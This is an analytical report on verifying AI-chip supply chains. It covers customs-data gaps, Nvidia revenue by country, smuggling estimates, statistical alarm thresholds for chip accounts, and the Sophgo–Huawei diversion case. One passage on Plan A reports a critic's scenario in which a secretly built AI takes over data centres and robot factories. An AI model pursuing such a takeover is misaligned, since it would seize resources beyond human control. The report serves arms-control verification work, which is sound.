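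Where customs publishes shipment weights, value per kilogram can help separate expensive servers from cheap ones. Suppose an AI server costs $300,000 and weighs 130 kg, while an ordinary server costs $8,000 and weighs 25 kg. That is about $2,300 per kilogram for the AI server and $320 for the ordinary one. A shipment at the higher value is worth a closer look, although other expensive electronics could have a similar value per kilogram.

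OEC's figures come from BACI, a research database that reconciles exporters' and importers' reports into a single value for each trade flow. This is convenient for studying world trade, but it removes the asymmetries between the two reports, so BACI can't be used to find them. BACI also lists Taiwan, the main source of AI servers, under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), where a newcomer could easily overlook it.

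One country's trade records can establish little on their own. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. Buyers may have been hurrying to beat American export rules due in May, Malaysia was building data centres, and some of the computers may have been bound for other countries. Tom's Hardware also points out that customs codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Laptops do have their own six-digit code, but figures for the whole 8471 heading include them. Malaysia's import records could confirm that the computers arrived, but couldn't establish whether they stayed in the country.

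### Malaysia's exports to China

The trade between Malaysia and China is more revealing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI. By the formula above,

Asymmetry = (3.8 − 0.6) ÷ 2.2 = 145%

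Freight and insurance can't explain a gap of $3.2 billion. Even if they added 10% to the value of every server, they would account for about $350 million. Timing doesn't explain it either, unless most of two years' exports had left Malaysia before January 2024.

Re-exports are a more plausible innocent explanation for the gap. China generally lists imports by country of origin, so it would record a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as Malaysian. Malaysia might have recorded the same server as an export to Singapore. An analyst could test this by checking whether Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong were large enough to fill the gap, and whether those two places recorded similar re-exports to China. Malaysian exporters may also have declared goods as parts that Chinese importers declared as servers.

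Smuggling would produce the same pattern. A smuggler has to deceive the exporting country but has less reason to deceive China, where selling these chips is legal, as Epoch AI notes. Smugglers also had less reason to lie to Malaysia's customs service before July 2025, when the country's notice rule took effect, although American export rules already applied. A gap that widened sharply after that month would therefore fit smuggling better than one that was constant over the two years.

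The gap doesn't show what was inside the servers. Some may have had ordinary processors or AI chips that China could legally buy. Shipment records sometimes name the product, but they have revealed few restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap between Malaysia's and China's figures. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so its total leaves out any that careful smugglers didn't name.

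Smugglers who give the same false description to both customs services create no gap between the two countries' figures, so a small gap does not prove that the trade was reported honestly.

### Epoch AI's chip-imports explorer

In October 2026 Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI introduced an explorer that uses trade data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. It combines customs records from many countries with data on domestic production, since a Huawei accelerator made and installed in China never crosses a border. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself, and the remaining 18% or so in the rest of the world.

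Estimates like these inherit the problems of the customs codes, and they also require converting dollars into computing power, at a rate that varies widely between countries. By Epoch AI's figures, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted them. Those chips provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at about $82,000 each, compared with about $31,000 for an actual H100. An analyst who applied the H100 price to those imports would overstate their computing power by a factor of more than two and a half.

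Re-exports can cause further errors. A server that enters Malaysia legally and then secretly leaves for China would stay in Malaysia's total. If China recorded its arrival, an analyst who added up the two countries' imports could count it twice.

Epoch AI's smuggling report from April allows a rough check of the Chinese share. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, which implies that China has about 9% of the total, or about 6% without the smuggled chips. The explorer's 10% is closer to the figure that includes them, but it covers a later period and comes from the same organisation, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the 10% is right.

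### Where Nvidia's revenue comes from

Company accounts also divide sales by country, but "country" can mean several things. If an American cloud company orders accelerators through its Singapore office, has a Taiwanese firm build them into servers and installs the servers in Malaysia, the sale could be listed under any of the four countries.

| Basis | Country credited with the sale |
|---|---|
| Billing address | Singapore |
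| First shipping destination | Taiwan |
| Customer's headquarters | United States |
| Final location | Malaysia |

Until mid-2025 Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by billing address. On that basis, Singapore accounted for $9.0 billion of its $44.1 billion revenue in the quarter to April 2025, according to Voronoi's *Nvidia Quarterly Revenue by Geographic Region* (2025). Wccftech reports from Nvidia's filing that Singapore's share was 22% in the following quarter, which is about $10.3 billion.

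Nvidia said in its filing for the quarter to October 2024, which CapEdge reproduces, that most shipments linked to Singapore revenue went elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore itself were "insignificant". Customers used Singapore for centralised invoicing. Mistaking those billing figures for deliveries would put more than a fifth of Nvidia's products in a city-state of six million people, which might suggest smuggling. The figures don't show diversion, but they don't rule it out either, since an invoice doesn't show where the goods ended up.

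Nvidia changed the basis to the customer's headquarters in the quarter that ended in October 2025 and recalculated earlier years to match. edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, taken from Nvidia's annual report, has the new figures:

| Customer's headquarters | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $77.5 billion | $149.6 billion |
| Taiwan | $23.6 billion | $42.3 billion |
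| China, including Hong Kong | $25.0 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Other | $4.4 billion | $4.3 billion |

Nvidia no longer lists Singapore separately in its revenue breakdown. In the first half of its fiscal year ending January 2026, it billed about $19 billion to Singapore. Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for $4.3 billion of revenue in the whole year, so at least about $15 billion of the Singapore billing must have come from companies headquartered in those three places.

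The new headquarters-based figures show more clearly who buys Nvidia's chips, but they still don't show where the chips are. Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location. Taiwan's $42.3 billion presumably includes sales to server makers that ship their machines worldwide. If a front company bought chips for a Chinese customer, the sale would be counted under the front company's country.

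American customers provided 69% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest year and Chinese customers 9%, close to the explorer's 72% and 10%. The match is partly a coincidence, since the shares were 63% and 14% over the three years in the annual report. Sales for an American company's data centre in Malaysia also count towards the United States in the revenue figures, but should count towards Malaysia in customs data.

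Even in honest trade, revenue and customs figures can differ by billions of dollars. In 2025 China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore, $3.4 billion from Malaysia and about $2 billion directly from the United States, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. These imports total about $11 billion, but *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* reports that the three largest American toolmakers alone earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. It quotes an analyst who attributes the rise in imports from Southeast Asia mainly to American toolmakers expanding their factories there. The rest of the difference could come from factories in other countries, servicing, or financial years that don't match the calendar.

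Revenue is more useful as a check on the total number of accelerators sold, but only if the analyst knows the price. Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* reports data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to July 2026. If all of that had come from accelerators sold at $31,000 each, Nvidia would have sold 2.87 million. Raising the assumed price by $1,000 lowers that estimate by 90,000, more than four times the 20,000 packages stolen in the earlier example. But the revenue also includes networking equipment and several models of accelerator, and outsiders have to take average prices from press reports and analysts, as *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) does.

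### Estimating total smuggling from both ends

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is itself a cross-check, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer. Epoch AI estimated the total once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale in China. These are the results to the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Evidence | Median | 90% interval |
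|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases that adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on whether those allegations are true. Epoch AI discounts the list for false or exaggerated claims, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has become public. Its median estimate of that share is 25%, with a range of 10–80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Without the discount, 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% of smuggling had become public and 2.8 million if 10% had.

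Jacob Feldgoise, who studied chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also treats the known schemes as a minimum in an interview with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Epoch AI is more cautious because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China, but it still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher.

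The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the ranges are 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. The geometric means of the endpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI assumes that these sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, which raises the estimate to 144,000.

The two estimates agree reasonably well, but their ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one estimate were wrong by a factor of three. The estimates also share some evidence. Several cases appear on both lists, and servers that reporters saw for sale in China may be the ones that prosecutors say left through Super Micro's customer. Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which narrows the combined range, but this is justified only to the extent that their errors are unrelated.

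An earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 2024 alone. Epoch AI compares it with its own figures for that year:

| Estimate for 2024 | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |

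The chip counts are close, partly because Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales in 2024 from CNAS. The estimates of computing power differ more because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes about 83% were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67%, with more of the older A100s.

Malaysia's missing exports are a third kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on reporters or prosecutors finding the smugglers. If all $3.2 billion of them were smuggled servers, at the prices and chip mix Epoch AI assumes for the Super Micro case, they would contain about 100,000 accelerators, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Some of these chips may also be among those allegedly missing from Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, so adding the 180,000 to the other estimates could count them twice.

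## Deciding how large a gap must be to raise an alarm

An alarm threshold is the size of gap above which inspectors investigate. It should depend on how large a loss would do real harm and how large a gap honest counting errors can produce. If the harmful loss is much larger than the likely error, the threshold is easy to set. For some proposed agreements, the harmful loss is far smaller than the likely error, so no threshold on totals will work.

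### How many missing accelerators would matter

Chips have no natural equivalent of the plutonium in one bomb, but an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size comes close to supplying one. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. If the banned run takes F operations, an accelerator can do r per second, the software keeps it usefully busy for a fraction u of the time, and a secret project has T seconds before somebody finds it, then

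Accelerators needed = F ÷ (r × u × T)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The next table assumes that chips achieve half of this rate in practice, that the project stays hidden for six months, and that each accelerator in the illustrative chain does the work of 2.3 H100s, which is roughly right for a B200. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

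| Training run | H100s needed | Illustrative accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ban | 127 | 55 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-R1 | 507 | 220 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12,700 | 5,500 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 127,000 | 55,000 |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites fits the ban well, since 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Under that treaty, a significant quantity for chips would be about 55 of the 977,275 accelerators in the illustrative year.

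Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, can tolerate far more hidden chips. It makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so a small secret project would have little that its rivals lacked. In an online discussion that the AI Futures Project opened, a defender of the plan said that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage. The defender thought it might gain one if the world had dismantled its chip industry, because nobody else would have much computing power. A critic replied that Plan A could be more vulnerable than a world without a chip industry, since a secretly built and smarter AI could take over some of the huge legal data centres and robot factories around it. On that view, the harm depends on what an AI running on the hidden chips could take over, and 100,000 chips are too many to ignore.

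For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner says this is about as many as one or two leading AI supercomputers contained as of early 2026. A theft of 10,000 chips would be between 2% and 5% of one such supercomputer.

Satellites provide another benchmark. They reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and might miss smaller ones. An eight-accelerator B200 server can draw about 14 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run fewer than 6,000 B200s. Chip accounts are most useful if they can detect losses below that size, because a larger hoard in one building may be visible from space anyway. (A thief could of course use several buildings.)

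About 5,000 accelerators therefore seems a defensible significant quantity for an agreement concerned with training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. An agreement that halts AI development needs a significant quantity about a hundred times smaller.

### Percentages and growing output

Some proposals express the tolerable loss as a share. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit, leaving up to 1.5% elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, so 1.5% would be about 17,000 chips today. The project's 80% interval for the unmonitored share of the world's computing power reportedly starts at 0.1%, or about 20,000 of today's chips.

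These shares are forecasts of how many chips, old and new, would stay hidden after a thorough search, so they shouldn't be read as alarm thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips have no known owner, so old chips would make up most of the hidden chips at the start of any agreement. Precise accounts of new production can keep that number from growing but can't reduce it.

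A fixed percentage threshold also allows more chips to go missing each year without an alarm. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the illustrative chain's output grew at that rate, 1% of it would rise in three years from about 9,800 accelerators to the equivalent of 153,000 in computing power.

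A small untracked share can become a large amount of computing power as the total grows. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, total computing power would grow about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. An untracked share of 0.1% in 2040 would then be ten times the total when the growth began.

Whether the threshold should be a percentage of all chips or a fixed number depends on the purpose of the agreement. If two countries want to stop each other from gaining a lead, a percentage is reasonable, because 10,000 hidden chips give less of an advantage when each side has a hundred million. But if they want to stop anyone from building a particular kind of AI system, the number of chips needed doesn't rise because other people own more, and it falls as algorithms improve. In that case governments should set the threshold as a number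 of H100-equivalents and lower it from time to time, even though counting will then have to become more accurate as output grows.

### The calculation for one packaging line

The packaging line's balance shows how small a loss good accounts could detect. It takes two dies to make a package, so it is easiest to count dies in pairs:

Unaccounted for = (opening work in process + die pairs received) − (accelerators shipped + packages scrapped + closing work in process)

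If nothing is stolen and 155,000 packages are in process at both the start and end of the year, this is (155,000 + 1,007,500) − (977,275 + 30,225 + 155,000) = 0.

Now assume that the count of die pairs has a standard error of 0.2%, the count of shipped accelerators 0.1% and each count of work in process 1%. Inspectors check the scrap item by item, so it adds no error. The formula for the standard error of a nuclear balance then gives

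√(2,015² + 977² + 1,550² + 1,550²) = about 3,134 packages

As in the Rokkasho example, a 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 5,200 packages. A theft must reach 3.29 standard errors, or about 10,300 packages, to have a 95% chance of detection. A theft of exactly 5,200 would raise the alarm only half the time, because counting errors are as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with an error of 4% in every count except scrap.

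| Quantity | Amount | Error with careful counts | Error at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die pairs received | 1,007,500 | 2,015 | 40,300 |
| Accelerators shipped | 977,275 | 977 | 39,091 |
| Packages scrapped | 30,225 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening work in process | 155,000 | 1,550 | 6,200 |
| Closing work in process | 155,000 | 1,550 | 6,200 |
| **Standard error of the balance** | | 3,134 | 56,825 |
| **Alarm threshold (× 1.645)** | | 5,155 | 93,477 |
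| **Loss with a 95% chance of detection (× 3.29)** | | 10,310 | 186,954 |

Inspectors would almost certainly notice the theft of 20,000 packages in the earlier example if the counts were careful, but with 4% errors the same theft would raise an alarm only about 10% of the time, barely more often than when nothing is stolen. At that error rate, a thief could take almost a fifth of the year's output before detection became likely.

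Even the careful accounts fall short of the 5,000-accelerator goal. They would detect the theft of 5,500 accelerators, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, only 54% of the time. They have practically no chance of detecting the theft of 55, the number that matters under the draft treaty, so a treaty that strict would have to rely on serial numbers and searches for secret production.

Unfinished packages account for about half of the variance, although they are a small part of the year's flow. If the packager listed each one and inspectors verified the list, the standard error would fall to about 2,240 and the detectable loss to 7,400. The chance of catching a theft of 5,500 would rise to 79%.

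Inspectors could add a second balance based on HBM stacks. If they counted the stacks to 0.2% as well and averaged the two balances, the standard error would still be about 2,800, because both balances use the same figures for shipments and work in process. The HBM balance is useful mainly because a dishonest packager would have to falsify it too.

### What public estimates can resolve

A 4% error is about the best that public data offer. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's three-nanometre wafer volumes from revenue, assuming a price of $20,000 per wafer, and compares the results with SemiAnalysis's estimates. The last column below shows the wafer price at which the two sets of estimates would agree.

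| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference | Price at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 29,000 (13%) | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 17,000 (6%) | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 32,000 (11%) | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 15,000 (4%) | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suggests that the true average price may vary between quarters with the mix of customers and processes. That is plausible, though two of the four prices are slightly above $22,000, the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Nobody outside TSMC can tell which estimate is more accurate, and the error in each could be larger than the difference between them.

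At the illustrative chain's rate of about 19.5 accelerators per wafer, even the smallest difference, 15,000 wafers, is enough for 293,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's estimate is also higher in all four quarters. Random differences would partly cancel out over the year, but these add up to 93,000 wafers, or 8%.

Estimates for the other components are no more precise. Reports of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 differ by 10,000 wafers a month, enough for 150,000 of the illustrative packages. Micron estimates the 2025 HBM market at $35 billion and Goldman Sachs at $36 billion. Epoch AI reasonably treats these estimates as agreeing, but at an assumed $13 per gigabyte, the $1 billion difference would buy the memory for about 400,000 B200s.

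Public data can therefore show stockpiling on a national scale, as they did with Chinese purchases of HBM in late 2024, but they can't confirm or rule out a theft of 20,000 accelerators. A gap of that size in public figures probably comes from an error in one of the analyst's assumptions.

### Small thefts over a long time

A thief can stay below the threshold by stealing slowly. If someone takes 2,000 packages a year from the carefully counted line, each annual balance has only a 16% chance of raising an alarm, and the losses reach 10,000 packages after five years.

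Inspectors can respond by adding up the yearly gaps. This cancels some of the error, because one year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock. If the packager overcounts that stock, the first year's gap is too small and the second year's is too large by the same amount, so the sum is unaffected. Errors in the stock counts affect the sum only if they are in the first opening count or the last closing count.

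The errors in receipts and shipments cancel less completely. If they are independent from year to year, the standard error of the five-year total is about 5,500 packages, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 57% chance of detecting the theft. Five separate annual tests would have about the same chance of raising at least one alarm, but they would also have a 23% chance of raising a false alarm at a plant with no theft. If the same error recurs every year, the standard error of the total rises to 11,400 packages and the chance of detection falls to 22%.

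Waiting five years is also unattractive, because the thief has been using the chips in the meantime. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test checks the running total after every balance. The usual version is Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

New score = the larger of 0 and (old score + latest gap − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary errors from building up in the score. Because the score never goes below zero, years of good results can't offset a later theft. Inspectors investigate when the score exceeds a limit. A common choice is an allowance of half a standard error and a limit of four standard errors.

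Suppose the packager lists all its work in process individually and closes the balance every week. If receipts and shipments have the same percentage errors as before, the standard error of a week's balance is about 43 packages. The allowance is then 22 packages and the limit is 172, while a test of each week alone would raise an alarm at a gap of 71. In this invented example, theft begins in week 3.

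| Week | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | −39 | 0 |
| 3 | 56 | 34 |
| 4 | 34 | 46 |
| 5 | 65 | 89 |
| 6 | 30 | 97 |
| 7 | 60 | 135 |
| 8 | 52 | 165 |
| 9 | 47 | 190 |

No single gap reaches 71, but the score passes 172 in week 9. If weekly errors are independent, a thief who takes 43 packages a week sets off the alarm after about eight weeks on average, with about 360 packages taken. One who takes only 11 a week sets it off after about a year and a half, with about 800 taken. At a plant where nothing is stolen, the test gives a false alarm roughly once in six and a half years, compared with once every 20 weeks for a weekly test at the 5% level. Inspectors can also run a single-week test with a high threshold, to catch a large theft in the week it happens.

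These results assume that errors are independent, but many errors in a chip factory won't be. If a faulty scanner at the exit misses 43 accelerators every week, the balance looks the same as if someone were stealing 43 a week, and the test raises an alarm after about eight weeks although nothing is missing. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the same error recurs every week.

The annual calculation already assumes errors of this kind. If each of the 2,015,000 good dies had an independent 0.2% chance of being miscounted, most mistakes would cancel out and the total would typically be wrong by only about 60 dies. A standard error of 0.2% in the total, or 4,030 dies (2,015 pairs), makes sense only if something causes many mistakes in the same direction, such as a bad scanner or a misunderstood reporting rule.

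Inspectors can look for such causes by recounting some shipments by hand with their own equipment. They will never detect theft that began before the accounts did if they take the shortcut of treating the average gap in the first few months as normal and watching for changes, because that baseline already includes the theft.

### False alarms against missed diversion

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it, and that depends on how often alarms are real. Suppose someone steals 10,300 packages from the line with careful counts in one year out of 50, and nothing in the other 49.

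| False alarm rate | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting the theft | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,200 | 95% | 28% |
| 1% | 7,300 | 83% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9,700 | 58% | 92% |

At the 5% level, nearly three-quarters of alarms would be false even with a good test, because honest years are much more common than dishonest ones. A government that treated each alarm as proof of cheating would usually be wrong. More accounts also produce more false alarms. If 40 sites each closed a balance every quarter, inspectors would get eight false alarms a year at the 5% level, and about one every six years at 0.1%.

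A false alarm may mean only a few days spent rechecking a packaging line's records, while accelerators stolen in a missed diversion may never be recovered, which is a reason for a low threshold. But if an alarm automatically halts production or leads one country to accuse another, a few false ones could destroy the agreement. The sensible solution is to use two thresholds. A gap above 5,200 would lead to a private recount, and governments would be told only if the gap exceeded 9,700 or the recount confirmed a smaller one.

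How accurate the chip counts need to be also depends on the rest of the agreement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that robust audits could limit the error in AI companies' reports of how they use their computing power to about 6%, even if the companies try to cheat. For a company with the illustrative year's accelerators, an error of 6% equals the work of nearly 59,000 accelerators. The chip account's standard error is only about 0.3%, so money may be better spent on improving audits of use than on making the counts more precise. But hidden accelerators are more dangerous than misreported ones, because nobody audits them and their owner can use every one for banned work.

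A packager that knows its own counting errors can calculate the threshold, so inspectors can't keep it secret. But they can investigate some gaps below the threshold at random, so that the packager can't be sure any theft is small enough to be safe.

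## Tracing a gap to its cause

When a gap crosses the alarm threshold, inspectors know how many units are missing and between which two counts, but not yet whether anyone took them. A late delivery, a conversion error and a theft can all produce the same gap, so inspectors next look for a record or an object that would look different in each case.

### What different gaps suggest

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | What separates them |
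|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus dies without matching HBM | The designer is storing dies, or the product uses no HBM | The customer is passing dies to someone with a separate memory supply | Count the stored dies; open a sample of the declared product |
| Surplus HBM without packages | The designer bought memory early, or the line made models with fewer stacks | Someone is building secret packages or reselling stacks | Count the stored stacks; compare them with dies by design |
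| Packages missing before server assembly | They are in transit or back at final test | Someone stole or secretly sold them | Match serial numbers and carriers' receipts; trace the late units |
| Servers missing after delivery | They are in storage, waiting for a building or power | The buyer resold them | Visit at short notice and switch on a random sample |
| No gap at all | Nothing is missing | The customer is false, two false entries cancel out, or the whole chain is secret | Random visits; laboratory examination of chips on the market |

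Comparing the gaps for different parts helps identify the cause. If dies and memory stacks are missing in the same ratio as in a finished package, as in the earlier theft from the packaging plant, whole packages are probably missing. If stacks are missing but every die is accounted for, someone may have sold memory, or the inspector may have assumed the wrong number of stacks per package.

How a gap in the running total changes over time also helps identify its cause. A gap from a timing error should close when the late goods arrive, while a gap from a single theft stays the same size. A conversion error keeps widening the gap in proportion to output, but steady theft can do the same.

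### An inquiry in six steps

Inspectors should start with inexpensive checks that don't involve accusing anyone. But they should seal the reject store and copy the stock list on the first day, before telling the packager how large the gap is. Otherwise a dishonest packager would have time to fill the shelves to match it.

The table below gives a suggested order and timetable for tracing a gap, using an invented case in which the example packaging line ends the year with 12,000 packages unaccounted for.

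| Step | Who decides | Finished by | Finding | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck dates and conversions | Inspectorate's analysts | Day 3 | The packager booked 5,000 die pairs in December that arrived in January | 7,000 |
| Reconcile serial numbers | Analysts | Week 1 | Server makers have 1,500 accelerators that the packager's scanner missed | 5,500 |
| Recount stock | Lead inspector | Week 2 | Staff had overlooked 800 part-built packages | 4,700 |
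| Sample rejects | Lead inspector | Week 3 | 7 of 230 rejects are dummies, which implies about 900 in all | 5,600 |
| Inspect at short notice | Head of inspectorate | Week 5 | Inspectors can't find the missing packages | 5,600 |
| Escalate | Governments | Week 6 | | |

The gap grows at the fourth step because the packager had recorded the dummies as failed packages, and the account had subtracted them as losses. After the third step, the gap was below the alarm threshold of about 5,200, so inspectors who stopped there would have missed the dummies. They should finish sampling the rejects even if the gap has already shrunk. A dummy is much stronger evidence than the total gap, since no honest counting error produces one.

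The six-week deadline is based on the eight-to-ten-week production lag. A thief who takes loose parts needs roughly two months to turn them into accelerators, and probably longer on a secret production line.

However, those two months start with the theft. If firms report quarterly and have a month to file, parts stolen on the first day of a quarter have been gone for about 17 weeks when the report arrives. Only parts stolen in the last four weeks of the quarter would still be in packaging. Analysts should therefore do the first two steps continuously from the handover log and keep the quarterly balance as a backstop. Missing finished units have no packaging delay, so inspectors should go straight to serial numbers and site visits.

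The lead inspector needs the power to order a recount or open the reject store without asking a government first. Governments should decide whether to accuse another country or halt production. As an intermediate step, a supplier can suspend deliveries to one customer, which is quick and easy to reverse.

Real investigations have taken much longer than six weeks. According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), the inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, but investigators did not request Nvidia's sales records until May 2025.

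### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

The most important real test of these ideas is the case of Huawei, which obtained millions of dies made by TSMC after American sanctions cut off its supply in September 2020. According to the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Chinese design firm Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers in 2023 and 2024, as if for its own products, and diverted them to Huawei. The dies went into Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators.

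TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found the link by opening a 910B. The discovery became public in October 2024, and TSMC said it had contacted the US Commerce Department itself (TechNode, *Huawei AI chip possibly made by TSMC, triggering US export control investigation*, 2024). Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* adds that TSMC had received a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Huawei processor.

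TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct business relationship with Huawei and sent TSMC a report in its defence (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*). A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several 910Cs as well, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)).

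The number of dies Huawei received is less clear. Government officials told the think tank CSIS that Huawei received more than 2 million (*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives 2.9 million, and the House Select Committee on China (2025) gives nearly 3 million. At CSIS's estimate of 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take more than 36,000 wafers even if every die worked.

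The difference affects any estimate of what Huawei has left. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The next table treats all the 2024 units as 910Bs, which have one die each instead of the 910C's two. It uses the 75% packaging yield given earlier for the 910C and ignores packaging losses for the 910B.

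| Dies | If TSMC supplied 2.0 million | If TSMC supplied 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| In 910Bs shipped | 659,000 | 659,000 |
| In 910Cs shipped | 1,306,000 | 1,306,000 |
| In failed 910C packages | 435,000 | 435,000 |
| **Left over** | **−400,000** | **500,000** |

If the lower figure is right, Huawei must have got at least 400,000 dies from another foundry, presumably SMIC. If the higher one is right, it could have shipped every accelerator without SMIC and still had half a million dies in stock. The number of finished chips is less disputed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together contain 1.9 million dies.

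Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in April 2025 that TSMC was being fined $1 billion, but the House committee still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

### Where Huawei got its memory

Huawei also needed about four HBM stacks for each die. CSIS's industry sources said the company had stockpiled enough for at least a year's production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the US planned to restrict HBM sales to China. The restrictions took effect in December, so Huawei had months to prepare.

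Patel and colleagues counted 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied directly to China, including the 7 million of December 2024. Other suppliers and routes brought their total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis, which published both analyses, attributed all 13 million to Huawei in April 2025 but to China as a whole in September, so Huawei's share is uncertain.

Some HBM reportedly still reached China after the ban, by a route that could have left the accounts balanced. The controls covered HBM sold on its own but allowed sales of chips containing it if the chips were weak enough. Patel and colleagues report that CoAsia, a distributor, sent Samsung HBM stacks to Faraday, a chip design service, which had them packaged beside a cheap logic die. Buyers in China could then melt the solder and recover the memory. Patel and colleagues suspect that the packager used weak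 solder to make this easy.

In a chip account, every one of those stacks would have entered a packaging line and left it in a declared package. To detect the diversion, an inspector would have had to test a package and ask what it could be used for. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed this trade had stopped, because CoAsia's revenue had returned to normal.

### Would matched accounts have exposed Sophgo?

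No public account of the case alleges that TSMC miscounted. If Sophgo confirmed what it received, the shipper-receiver difference would have been zero. The lie was about what the dies were for and who would get them. TSMC said in its annual report that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses its chips (Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025)). A foundry's own records do have this limit, which is a good reason to compare them with records from later stages.

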